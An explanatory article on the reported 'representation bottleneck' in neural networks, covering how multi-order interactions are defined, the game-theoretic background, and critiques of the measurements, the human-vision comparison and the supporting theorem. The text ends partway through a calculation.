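# The representation bottleneck: whether neural networks fail to learn interactions of middle complexity

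## What an interaction of a given order is

The representation bottleneck is a reported pattern in deep neural networks in which two parts of an input have a large joint effect on the output when very few or nearly all of the other parts are visible, but a much smaller one when about half are. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) first described it and was an oral presentation at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An extended version, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, December 2025), renames the effect and claims that it occurs in vision and language transformers and in networks that classify 3D point clouds.

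The 2021 abstract makes a stronger claim, that a network "usually fails to learn interactions of intermediate complexity". Whether the measurements support this claim depends on what they measure, and "complexity" refers to two different things.

### Scores on partly hidden inputs

We can divide an input to a trained network into $n$ variables, which can be image patches, words or the columns of a table. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ variables. For any subset $S$, $v(S)$ is the network's output, as a single number, when only the variables in $S$ are visible. The network requires a value for every variable, so masking replaces each hidden variable with a fixed baseline value. Deng and colleagues use the variable's average over the data (for images, the average pixel value). So $v(N)$ is the output on the intact input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when every variable is replaced by its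 average.

For a classifier, any scalar output could serve as the score. Deng and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2. The choice of score can determine whether two patches interact. Suppose each patch adds 2.2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, whether or not the other is present. Then there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. But the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with one patch and only to about 0.99 with both, which would count as a sizeable negative interaction if probability were the score.

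*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, finds that the baseline also affects how many interactions a network appears to have, and calls the best choice of baseline an open problem. For example, suppose the output is $x_1x_2x_3$ and we hide the third variable by replacing it with its average, $b_3$. If $b_3$ is not zero, the output becomes $b_3x_1x_2$, so variables 1 and 2 interact even when every other variable is hidden, although the original function is a product of all three. Every interaction discussed below is relative to a score and a baseline.

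### The definition

Pick two variables $i$ and $j$, and a context $S$, meaning a set of other variables left visible. The joint effect of the pair in that context is

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) + v(S)\big] - \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) + v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

Computing it takes four runs of the network. The terms are easiest to read when grouped as $[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})] - [v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)]$, which is what $i$ adds to the score when $j$ is visible minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is hidden. If seeing the nose in a photograph raises the mouth's contribution by 0.1, the interaction is 0.1. A negative value means that each variable reduces the other's contribution, as happens when the two provide redundant evidence.

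The multi-order interaction of order $m$ is the average of this quantity over all contexts of exactly $m$ variables:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},\ |S|=m}\big[\Delta v(i,j,S)\big].$$

The order $m$ runs from 0, where every variable outside the pair is replaced by its average, to $n-2$, where they all keep their actual values. Each of these two orders has only one context. An order in between has $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts, which is about $2.5\times10^{28}$ for 100 variables and $m=49$, so in practice researchers estimate the average over contexts from a sample.

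In the extended version, Deng and colleagues explain that the different orders describe the same pair under minimal, partial and near-complete context, rather than simpler and more elaborate pairs. In their example of a bird's head, low order means two patches of the head with hardly anything else showing, and high order means the same two patches with the body, pose and background in view.

### Where the measure came from

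The measure comes from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the sequences in which the team could assemble. In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the idea to groups of players. For two players, the Shapley interaction index is one player's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus that player's value when the other is always absent. If a network's variables are the players and its score is the winnings, the index for a pair is the unweighted average of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over all orders.

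Splitting the index by context size is more recent. Deng and colleagues credit it to *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which studies dropout, a training method that switches off random units of a network. That paper takes the definition from a short companion text, *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to explain why dropout reduces overfitting, and argued that it does so by weakening interactions. They plotted interaction strength by order for two image classifiers of the VGG family and found that low orders made up the main part of it. Their curves are for interactions between units in a hidden layer, with zero as the baseline, so they are not directly comparable with the later curves for image patches.

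### The output as a sum of interactions

Multi-order interactions add up to the network's output in an exact way:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i\in N}\mu_i + \sum_{i\neq j}\ \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} w^{(m)}\, I^{(m)}(i,j), \qquad w^{(m)}=\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}.$$

Here $\mu_i = v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$ is the effect of showing variable $i$ alone, and the sum over $i\neq j$ counts each pair twice. The weights come from the Shapley value, which averages what variable $i$ adds when the variables are revealed one at a time in random order. Increasing the number of variables revealed before $i$ from $m$ to $m+1$ changes the average amount $i$ adds by the average of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over $j$. This change carries over to every later position of $i$ in the order, and there are $n-1-m$ of those. Averaging over the $n$ positions and $n-1$ possible partners gives $w^{(m)}$.

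The identity guarantees that the single effects and the pair interactions, taken over all orders, account for all of $v(N)$. Deng and colleagues conclude that each interaction can count as "a specific reason for the inference", but the identity doesn't support that conclusion. It holds for any assignment of scores to subsets, including the scores of an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so it carries no information about what training has produced.

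However, the terms in the formula do not each correspond to a separate mechanism. Suppose there are four variables, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the score is $x_1x_2$. The formula assigns half of the output to order 0, a third to order 1 and a sixth to order 2, even though the function is a single product. If the score is $x_1x_2x_3$, the three-way product gives twelve non-zero terms, one for each combination of three pairs, two directions and two orders.

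The weights also fall steeply as the order rises. An interaction of order $n-2$ counts for only $1/(n-1)$ as much as one of equal size at order 0, or 1/99 with 100 variables. The U-shaped curve plots the strength $J^{(m)}$, which leaves out these weights and uses absolute values. A high point on the curve means that interactions of that order are typically large, but they can still account for a small share of the output.

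### Two senses of "complex"

Complexity can mean either the size of the context, which is the $m$ in $I^{(m)}$, or the number of variables that must be present for a pattern to have any effect. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", an example from Ren and colleagues, the words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only when all three are present. That pattern has size three however long the sentence is.

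The Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, captures this second sense. For a set of variables $T$ it is

$$U(T) = \sum_{T'\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|T'|}\, v(T'),$$

the part of the score that appears only when every member of $T$ is visible, after subtracting whatever the smaller subsets already produce. Adding the dividends back together recovers every masked score: $v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}U(T)$, for all $2^n$ ways of masking the input.

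The two senses are linked, and the link follows in two steps. First put the sum of dividends into the definition of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$. Any pattern that lacks $i$, or lacks $j$, cancels among the four terms, and what remains is every pattern that contains both and otherwise draws only on the context:

$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} U(T\cup\{i,j\}).$$

Then average over contexts of size $m$. A given set $T$ of $t$ other variables contributes only when the random context happens to contain all of it, so

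$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} U(T\cup\{i,j\})\cdot \Pr(T\subseteq S), \qquad \Pr(T\subseteq S)=\binom{m}{t}\Big/\binom{n-2}{t}.$$

The probability is zero when $t>m$. Zhang and colleagues derived the same result in the dropout paper, in slightly different notation. Deng and colleagues state the link to Harsanyi dividends only for the sum over all orders, and that sum does not show which patterns enter at which order.

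At order 0, only the pair's own pattern counts. Larger patterns count for more as the context grows. When half of many variables are visible, a pattern that needs one variable besides the pair counts at half its value, one that needs three others at about an eighth, and one that needs ten others at about a thousandth. At order $n-2$, the probability is 1 for every $T$, so the interaction is the sum of all patterns that contain the pair, including the simplest. A large value at this order is therefore not evidence of a pattern that needs many variables.

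The formula also implies that if all the patterns containing a pair push the score in the same direction, the absolute size of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ can only stay level or rise with $m$. A fall from low to middle orders therefore requires larger patterns that push the score in the opposite direction from smaller ones.

In their 2020 technical note, Zhang and colleagues already wrote that $I^{(m)}$ reflects a "mixture" of interactions of different orders, and they proposed a purified version that averages only the patterns with exactly $m$ variables besides the pair. The bottleneck papers use the mixed version, but their wording often suggests the other sense, in which order is the number of variables in the pattern. The 2021 text describes high orders as interactions in which a massive number of variables "participate". In the slides for the conference talk, Deng and colleagues define order by the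 size of the context, but they draw simple concepts as patterns of few patches, moderately complex ones as patterns of more, and complex ones as patterns of very many. *MogaNet* (2022), a paper from outside the group that presents an image-recognition network and compares it with others by the same measure, shows a similar shift. It correctly explains order as the "scale of context" but then associates low orders with texture and middle orders with high-level features.

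Results differ under the second sense, in which order is the number of variables in the pattern. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), also from the laboratory, use this definition in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*. They counted as salient every pattern with a dividend above 5% of the largest, and found more salient patterns of middle size than of small or large size, partly because there are far more sets of middle size. They note that their count does not conflict with the bottleneck because the earlier work "used a different type of interaction". *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) also defines order by pattern size, and finds that the largest patterns are the hardest to learn under perturbations, with no special difficulty for those of middle size. All three results can be true, but a reader who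 takes "middle complexity" to mean patterns of middle size will draw a conclusion that the bottleneck measurements do not support.

### Four variables worked through

A few toy functions, worked out here, illustrate the difference. Each has four variables, equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the interaction is between variables 1 and 2. The possible contexts are the empty set, {3}, {4} and {3, 4}, so the order-1 interaction is an average of two numbers, one for {3} and one for {4}, while the order-0 and order-2 interactions are one number each.

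| Score | $\Delta v$, no context | $\Delta v$, {3} | $\Delta v$, {4} | $\Delta v$, {3, 4} | $I^{(0)}$ | $I^{(1)}$ | $I^{(2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2(1-x_3-x_4+2x_3x_4)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2(x_3-x_4)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain product has the same interaction at every order because the other variables don't affect how the pair interacts. Its interaction at the top order is as strong as any in the table, even though it is the simplest possible interaction by pattern size. For the three-way product, the interaction rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1 across orders 0, 1 and 2, because larger contexts are more likely to include variable 3. A product of all four variables would give 0, 0 and 1. All three functions have an interaction of 1 at order 2, so they can't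 be distinguished by that order alone.

In the third row the pair interacts only when both or neither of the other variables is visible, which gives a small bottleneck of 1, 0, 1. A dip requires opposing patterns, and here the pair alone contributes a dividend of 1, each of the two triples contributes −1, and the full set of four contributes 2. This function is, if anything, the most elaborate of the four. Its middle order is low because of the two triples, which are patterns of middle size, so a low middle order does not mean that a function lacks such patterns.

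In the last row, variable 3 switches the interaction on with a positive sign and variable 4 switches it on with a negative sign. The pair interacts strongly whenever exactly one of these variables is visible, but the two contexts of order 1 average to zero, leaving all three orders at zero. The purified version has the same problem because it also averages the opposing triples to zero. The absolute values in $J^{(m)}$ do not help because they are taken after averaging over contexts. Taking the absolute value of $\Delta v$ first would give 0, 1, 0 for this function, with the peak at the order where a bottleneck would have its low point.

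## The measured curve and the comparison with human vision

To compare orders across a whole network, Deng and colleagues reduce its interactions to one number per order. They take the absolute value of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$, the average joint effect of a pair over contexts of size $m$, and average it over pairs of variables and over the input samples $x$ in a dataset $\Omega$. They then divide by the mean of the same quantity over all orders:

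$$J^{(m)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in\Omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\big|I^{(m)}(i,j\,|\,x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{m'}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\Omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\big|I^{(m')}(i,j\,|\,x)\big|}.$$

This is the interaction strength, and the representation bottleneck is a U-shape in its curve. Because of the division, the values average 1 for every network, so the curve shows only how one order compares with the others in the same network. Suppose the average absolute interactions at low, middle and high order are 1, 0.5 and 1. The strengths are then 1.2, 0.6 and 1.2. If the high-order value rises to 4 and the others stay the same, the middle strength falls to 0.27. A deeper dip in one network than in another therefore doesn't mean that its middle-order interactions are weaker in absolute terms.

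### Image classifiers and tables

In their 2022 experiments, Deng and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets on labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. These are all convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small local filters. Strength was usually high for orders below $0.1n$ or above $0.9n$, and low near $0.5n$.

Computing the curve exactly is infeasible, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. They split each image into 16 × 16 patches and treated each patch as one variable. For each network, they sampled 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. They measured 13 orders, spaced at tenths of $n$ with extra points near the two ends. Even with sampling, one curve takes up to about 44 million runs of the network, which helps explain why they used only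 50 images.

They checked the estimates by repeating the sampling, using AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Repeated estimates differed on average by less than 5% of their size with more than 100 contexts, and by less than 10% with more than 200 pairs. The curve also kept its shape when they normalized each image separately before averaging, so the shape is not due to a few images with unusually large interactions.

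The remaining sampling error probably makes the plotted dip slightly shallower than the real one. An average over 100 contexts is noisy, and taking the absolute value of a noisy estimate makes it too large on average, so an interaction whose true value is zero comes out positive. The lowest and highest orders don't have this error because they have only one context each.

The choice of pairs is a more serious restriction. The formula averages over all pairs, but the image experiments used only pairs of patches that were at most two patches apart. Deng and colleagues chose neighbours because networks usually encode stronger interactions between them. The published image curves therefore describe how nearby patches interact as more of the picture is shown. They may not hold for distant parts of an object, such as the two eyes in a close-up of a face, which is one of the paper's examples of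 an interaction.

The experiments on tables avoid this problem because they used every pair of columns. Deng and colleagues trained two plain fully connected networks, with five and eight layers, on census records with 12 columns and on a television dataset with 10 columns of broadcast features, where the task is to detect commercials. The estimates can also be close to exact, because a pair has at most 252 contexts of any one size in the census data and at most 70 in the television data. But with 10 columns the orders run only from 0 to 8, so only order 0 lies below $0.1n$ and none lies above $0.9n$.

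High-order interactions are stronger in the networks trained on tabular data than in those trained on images. Deng and colleagues suggest that classifying tabular data depends mainly on high-order interactions, so the networks have to learn them. That may be right, but the curve alone isn't enough to establish it, because the highest-order interactions also include patterns that involve only two or three columns.

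### Transformers, point clouds and language

In the extended version of December 2025, presented as a journal version, Deng and colleagues add 32 combinations of network and dataset. Ten pair a vision transformer (ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT or Swin) with Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to let each part of the input exchange information with other parts, so they don't depend on small local filters as convolutional networks do. Another ten use networks such as PointNet, which classify 3D shapes from clouds of points. The last twelve apply four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT) to three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, news items by topic and sentences by whether they are grammatical.

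Deng and colleagues report the U-shape in all of these settings and call it universal. The vision transformers are the most informative addition, because they make it hard to attribute the curve to convolution. The language evidence is narrower, since all four models date from 2018 or 2019 and are used as classifiers with one score for the correct label. None is a large generative model. To test one, a researcher would first have to decide which output to use as the score, because such a model produces a probability for every possible next word.

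The extended version also tracks the curve during training. The U-shape is present by epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and stays stable to the end. Deng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "an intrinsic property of DNN learning dynamics". A curve from epoch 10 isn't enough to show this, because the shape might have been there before training began. Measuring the same network with its random starting weights would show whether it was. If it was, the weak middle orders could not be a failure of learning, although training might still preserve or deepen the dip.

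### Networks with a different curve

Graph neural networks take in a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule, and pass information along the links. In *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks from Multi-order Interactions*, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied how well these networks capture interactions between pairs of nodes in contexts of different complexity.

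Wu and colleagues base their explanation on how researchers build the graph. One standard method links each node to its nearest neighbours, and another links every node to every other. They argue that both methods keep the network from learning the order of interaction most informative for the task. They also call this a representation bottleneck, but they define it by what the task needs rather than by a dip at middle orders. To fix it, they rewire the graph during training according to the measured interactions, and they report better predictions of molecular properties and of the motion of physical systems. If, as they argue, different tasks need different orders, weak middle orders are a defect only when the task needs those orders.

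Feng, Ji and colleagues found a direct exception to the U-shape in the same kinds of network that Deng and colleagues used. In *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN’s Cognition*, they measured interactions in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs and on radar images of military vehicles. On photographs, low- and high-order interactions were strong and middle-order ones were weak, but on radar images the curve peaked in the middle. They attribute the difference to the background. In a photograph, a few patches of waves suggest a whale and rule out a lion, so a network can get evidence from almost any handful of patches. A radar target sits on a plain background, so the network needs to see a good part of the target.

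The measurements are rougher than the originals, with five images per class, 81 patches per image and 50 contexts. They stop at $0.9n$, so they miss the highest orders. The printed formula also omits the absolute value, which would let positive and negative interactions cancel if the code did the same. Still, a complete reversal with the same architectures is hard to explain as noise. If the reversal replicates, the U-shape depends on the data as well as the network.

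Architecture also affects the curve for ordinary photographs. *MogaNet* reports stronger middle-order interactions for its own design than for other convolutional networks, including some with unusually large filters. However, it counts everything from about $0.2n$ to $0.8n$ as middle, a much wider range than the region around $0.5n$ where Deng and colleagues place the low point. Because $J^{(m)}$ is relative, the flatter curve could reflect stronger middle interactions or weaker ones at the ends.

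### What the masks could contribute

All of these measurements use inputs that rarely occur in practice. At order 0, the input has at most two patches on a flat field of the average colour. At middle orders, it is a random mosaic with about half of the squares blank. It resembles a photograph only near the top order. The left and middle of the curve therefore depend on how a network responds to kinds of picture it rarely or never encountered in training.

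This could produce a dip. If a network can't recognize anything in a mosaic, its score may stay about the same whichever two patches we add, so the measured interaction will be close to zero. The same network might still combine those two patches well in an intact picture. The stability checks don't address this, because they vary the number of contexts and pairs but always use the average colour as the baseline. Ren and colleagues found that the choice of baseline changes how many interactions a network appears to have.

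*Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) hypothesizes that pretraining a network to fill in hidden parts of images, known as masked image modelling, helps it learn more middle-order interactions because it gets used to partly hidden images. The paper examines this by applying the code of Deng and colleagues to fine-tuned models. If the hypothesis is correct, the pretraining may teach useful relations that ordinary training misses, or it may simply make mosaics familiar, and a flatter curve would fit either explanation.

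However, unfamiliar images are probably not the whole explanation, because the U-shape also appears in tabular data. Replacing someone's age with the average age in a table gives a fairly ordinary record, although an average of category codes can be meaningless. Another possible cause is the averaging over contexts, since effects of opposite sign cancel and middle orders have by far the most contexts.

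A direct test would repeat the measurement with several baselines, such as blurred patches or patches from other photographs. A plain vision transformer such as ViT would allow a cleaner test because it can process the visible patches alone, without filler. The extended version of the paper includes ViT but still defines masking as replacement by a baseline value. Until someone runs such a test, the low-order and middle-order strengths in images are best read as describing the network's response to masked pictures, which may not carry over to intact ones.

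### Do people show the opposite pattern?

In the 2022 paper, Deng and colleagues also claim that people show the reverse of the pattern found in networks. According to the conference slides, when only a few image patches or nearly all of them are visible, additional patches tell a person little, while a network extracts strong interactions from them. When about half are visible, a person learns much from additional patches, while the network's interactions are weak. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a horse and lists among its contributions that it "clearly proves that DNNs and humans use different types of visual concepts".

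It contains no experiment with people. The human side rests on intuition about what one can recognize, and the intuition concerns a different quantity. What a person learns from one more patch is a gain in recognition. An interaction is the change in one patch's gain when another patch appears. Let $\bar v(k)$ be the average score when $k$ randomly chosen patches are visible. The average gain from one more patch is $\bar v(k+1)-\bar v(k)$. If we average $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over all pairs, with signs kept, we get

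$$\bar v(m+2)-2\,\bar v(m+1)+\bar v(m),$$

which is the difference between two successive gains. The gain is the slope of the recognition curve, and the average interaction is its bend.

For example, a hypothetical observer who sees six patches in turn learns a lot from the middle ones but little from the first and last, as the paper says people do.

| Patches visible ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
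|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Gain from the next patch | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Average interaction at order $k$ | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.3 | | |

The gains peak in the middle, where the average interaction is zero. If all pairs behave alike, this observer's $J^{(m)}$ is lowest at the middle order. The full curve isn't a clean U, since it falls again at the two ends, but someone who measured only the middle would conclude that there is a bottleneck. If every patch instead adds the same amount to a network's score, the network has no interactions at any order, even though it gains steadily from each patch. Weak interactions are therefore not evidence for the paper's claim that a network given half the patches "extracts little information".

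The comparison also mixes two scales. The network's score is in log-odds, which have no upper limit, while we imagine human confidence on a scale that stops at certainty. If the last few patches raise the network's probability for the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999, its log-odds rise by 2.3, more than five times the rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A person asked how sure they are would hardly change their answer. The difference in scale may therefore explain part of the network's apparent gain from the last patches.

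Feng and colleagues showed 20 people photographs and radar images with 10% to 90% of the pixels hidden at random, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that a specific object was present. As more of the image was visible, confidence rose steeply over a narrow range and then levelled off. Photographs needed less visible area than radar images. These results support the rough idea that the last parts of a picture add little for people. They give less support to the idea that about half the picture is the crucial amount, because the position of the steepest rise depended on the type of image.

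Feng and colleagues then plot the change in people's confidence beside the networks' interaction curves, and conclude that networks resemble people on radar images and differ from them on photographs. That comparison has the same flaw, because it compares a slope (the change in confidence) with a curvature (the interactions). Researchers could easily collect data for a fairer comparison by having people and networks name the objects in the same masked images, then plot accuracy against the visible share of each image.

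Which patches are visible also matters. Shimon Ullman and colleagues reported in 2016 that people can recognize objects from very small crops of a photograph, and that trimming such a crop slightly can sharply reduce recognition. The network models they tested showed no comparable drop. The bottleneck paper's claim about human vision may hold for patches scattered across a picture, but it doesn't hold for small amounts of visual information in general, because people can get a great deal from one small connected piece.

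Other evidence also shows that networks and people classify images differently. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a comparison in which the parts of an object stay the same but their relation changes, such as when the part that was above is moved below. People then classify the object differently, but the network doesn't. This is a much better basis for a claim about human and machine vision, because people and the network are shown the same change and give the same kind of answer. However, the comparison tests the arrangement of parts and doesn't measure the effect of how many patches are visible.

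The main text of the extended version drops the human comparison. The 2022 abstract described a "cognition gap", but Deng and colleagues now write of an inherent representational bias in networks. Their new description of low-order interactions also conflicts with the 2022 paper's claim that people have difficulty recognizing them. In their example, where little more than a bird's head is visible, the pair of patches keeps "stable, easily recognizable semantics".

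## The proof offered for the bottleneck

The extended version drops the comparison with people but expands the 2022 paper's explanation of the U-shape. Deng and colleagues argue that middle-order interactions contribute much less than low- or high-order ones to the change in a network's weights at each training step, so the network learns the middle ones poorly. Their Theorem 1 gives the size of the contribution from each order. The algebra is short and correct if its assumptions hold. The weak points are those assumptions and the inference from the size of an order's contribution to how strongly the network learns interactions of that order.

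### From one training step to a curve

A network learns by repeatedly changing its weights $W$ to reduce a loss $L$, which measures its errors. For one training example, the change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,\nabla v(N).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, $g$ is how much the loss responds to the output, and $\nabla v(N)$ is the gradient of the output, meaning how much the output responds to each weight. The output $v(N)$ is a weighted sum of single effects and multi-order interactions, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. The update therefore splits into one part for the single effects and one part for each pair and order:

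$$\Delta W^{(m)}(i,j) = -\eta\,g\,w^{(m)}\,\nabla I^{(m)}(i,j),$$

where $w^{(m)}$ is the weight of order $m$ in the sum.

The interaction $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ is an average of the joint effect $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ over $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts, so its gradient is an average of that many gradients. Deng and colleagues assume that these gradients have mean zero, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every order, and are independent from one context to another. Under those assumptions they partly cancel, and an average of $k$ of them has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The size of the update through one pair at order $m$ is then proportional to

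$$F^{(m)} = \frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)}\Big/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}.$$

This is the learning strength, and its first factor is $w^{(m)}$. For $n=12$, the number of columns in the census data, it takes these values relative to order 0:

| Order $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
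| $F^{(m)}/F^{(0)}$ | 1 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The curve dips in the middle but is very lopsided. The lowest and highest orders have one context each, so their values differ only because of the weight $w^{(m)}$, and the value at the highest order is always $1/(n-1)$ of the value at the lowest.

### The three assumptions

Deng and colleagues checked the zero mean on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, using the weights of its first convolutional layer. For each of 10 images, they computed gradients for 10 pairs of patches and 1,000 contexts, with $0.05n$, $0.5n$ or $0.95n$ patches visible. They did this at initialization and after 40 epochs, and looked at the five directions in which the gradients varied most. The means were close to zero. After 40 epochs, the mean along the first direction at $0.5n$ was 0.0003, with a standard deviation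 of 0.87. The largest mean in their two tables was 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.98.

However, these means pool all the pairs and images, while the theorem requires the gradients of each pair to cancel across contexts. Suppose half the pairs had a consistently positive gradient and the other half a consistently negative one. The pooled mean would be zero, but averaging over more contexts wouldn't shrink the average gradient of any pair. The paper reports only the pooled means, though the gradients computed for the check could be used to test each pair separately. If a pair's gradients cancel, their average over 1,000 independent contexts should be about 1/32 as large as the spread of single contexts. If the averages for individual pairs were much larger than that, the argument would fail.

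The same check contradicts the assumption of equal variance. After 40 epochs, the standard deviation along the first direction is 0.40 at $0.05n$, 0.87 at $0.5n$ and 1.55 at $0.95n$. At initialization, it already rises from 0.10 to 0.17 to 0.23 across these orders. Deng and colleagues reply that this difference is negligible because the binomial term varies far more between orders. That is right when $n$ is in the hundreds, but less so when $n$ is small. With $n=12$, if we adjust for the measured standard deviations after 40 epochs, the curve would still dip, but its lowest point would rise from 0.03 to about 0.07 and its value at the top order from 0.09 to about 0.35.

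Independence is the most doubtful assumption, and Deng and colleagues report no check of it. It appears as a remark inside the 2022 proof, and the theorem as stated in the extended version lists only the zero mean and a common variance. Two random contexts that each show half of an image share about half of their visible patches, and the same weights process both. It would be surprising if their gradients were unrelated. If any two contexts have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average over $k$ contexts is

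$$\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big].$$

The variance of the averaged gradient levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$ as the number of contexts grows. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.01, its standard deviation therefore stays at or above a tenth of $\sigma$. If the gradients were independent, it would shrink to less than $10^{-37}$ of $\sigma$ for middle-order interactions among 256 patches.

### From the push to the learned interaction

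Even if all three assumptions held, $F^{(m)}$ would measure the size of one part of the update, which is different from how much an interaction grows. All the parts act on the same weights, and training applies only their sum. To a first approximation, one step changes an interaction by

$$\nabla I^{(m)}(i,j)\cdot\Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the whole update. The change therefore depends on how well the interaction's gradient lines up with the gradient of the full output. A middle-order interaction could grow quickly on updates that come mostly from low orders, if the two happen to point the same way.

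We could instead count only the change produced by an interaction's own part of the update. That change is proportional to $w^{(m)}$ times the squared length of the interaction's gradient, so it is divided by the number of contexts rather than by its square root. For $n=12$, order 6 would have about 0.002 of the strength of order 0, not 0.03. So $F^{(m)}$ is the wrong curve for this calculation too. Deng and colleagues rely on comparing the curves for learning strength and the interaction strength $J^{(m)}$, and don't derive a link between the two.

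A more basic problem is that ordinary training uses intact inputs, so the update depends on $v(N)$ alone. Masked inputs come in only when a researcher rewrites $v(N)$ as a sum of interactions. If we replaced hidden patches with blurred ones instead of the average colour, the same training step would split into different parts, but every weight would change by the same amount. Because these parts depend on a baseline chosen after training, we would need a further argument to show that they caused what happened during training.

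### The fit to measured curves

As evidence for the theorem, Deng and colleagues plot $F^{(m)}$ against the measured $J^{(m)}$ for ImageNet, dividing each curve by its value at order 0. For a 16 × 16 grid of patches, $n=256$, and the formula gives about $2\times10^{-11}$ at order 13 (roughly $0.05n$) and about $10^{-38}$ in the middle. The theoretical curve would spike at the first few orders, rise far less at the last few, and be almost zero in between. The measured strength, however, is usually high at all orders below $0.1n$.

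Deng and colleagues therefore replace $n$, the number of input variables, with a smaller number, $n'$, in the formula. They argue that networks represent features redundantly, so the "actual dimension" of a network's internal representation is much lower than $n$. The text of the 2022 paper gives neither the value of $n'$ nor a rule for choosing it. In the extended version, they write that $n'$ is much smaller than $n$ but again give no value. In their conference slides, they call the theoretical and true distributions "well matched" and do not mention the substitution.

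The choice matters a great deal, as the formula shows when we vary $n'$:

| $n'$ | Lowest point, relative to order 0 | Highest order, relative to order 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.0023 | 0.053 |
| 256 | about $10^{-38}$ | 0.004 |

A researcher who can choose $n'$ freely can match a dip of almost any depth, so a match in depth is weak support for the theorem. The proof also doesn't justify the substitution, because the binomial term counts subsets of input variables, and the number of those subsets doesn't depend on how redundant the internal features are. Estimating $n'$ independently, before looking at the measured curve, would make the comparison a real test.

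The formula constrains how the lowest-order and highest-order strengths relate. If a network's highest-order strength were half its lowest-order strength, matching both would require $n'=3$, which leaves only two orders and none between them. No value of $n'$ gives a curve with a deep dip between two ends of similar height.

The tabular networks would allow a cleaner comparison because their $n$ is only 10 or 12, which leaves much less reason to replace it. For the census data, the formula's value for the highest order is 0.09 times its value for the lowest. Deng and colleagues attribute the stronger high-order interactions in tables to the task, but the theorem's curve depends only on $n$.

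### A U-shape without learning

The same binomial term can enter the measurement directly, with no training involved. The calculation in this paragraph is original here and doesn't come from the papers. Suppose that the score $v(S)$ of every masked input is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The joint effect of a pair combines four scores, so its standard deviation is $2s$ in any context. For a given pair, no two contexts use the same score, so the joint effects are independent as well. The interaction of order $m$ averages $\binom{n-2}{m}$ of them, which leaves a standard deviation of

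$$2s\Big/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}.$$

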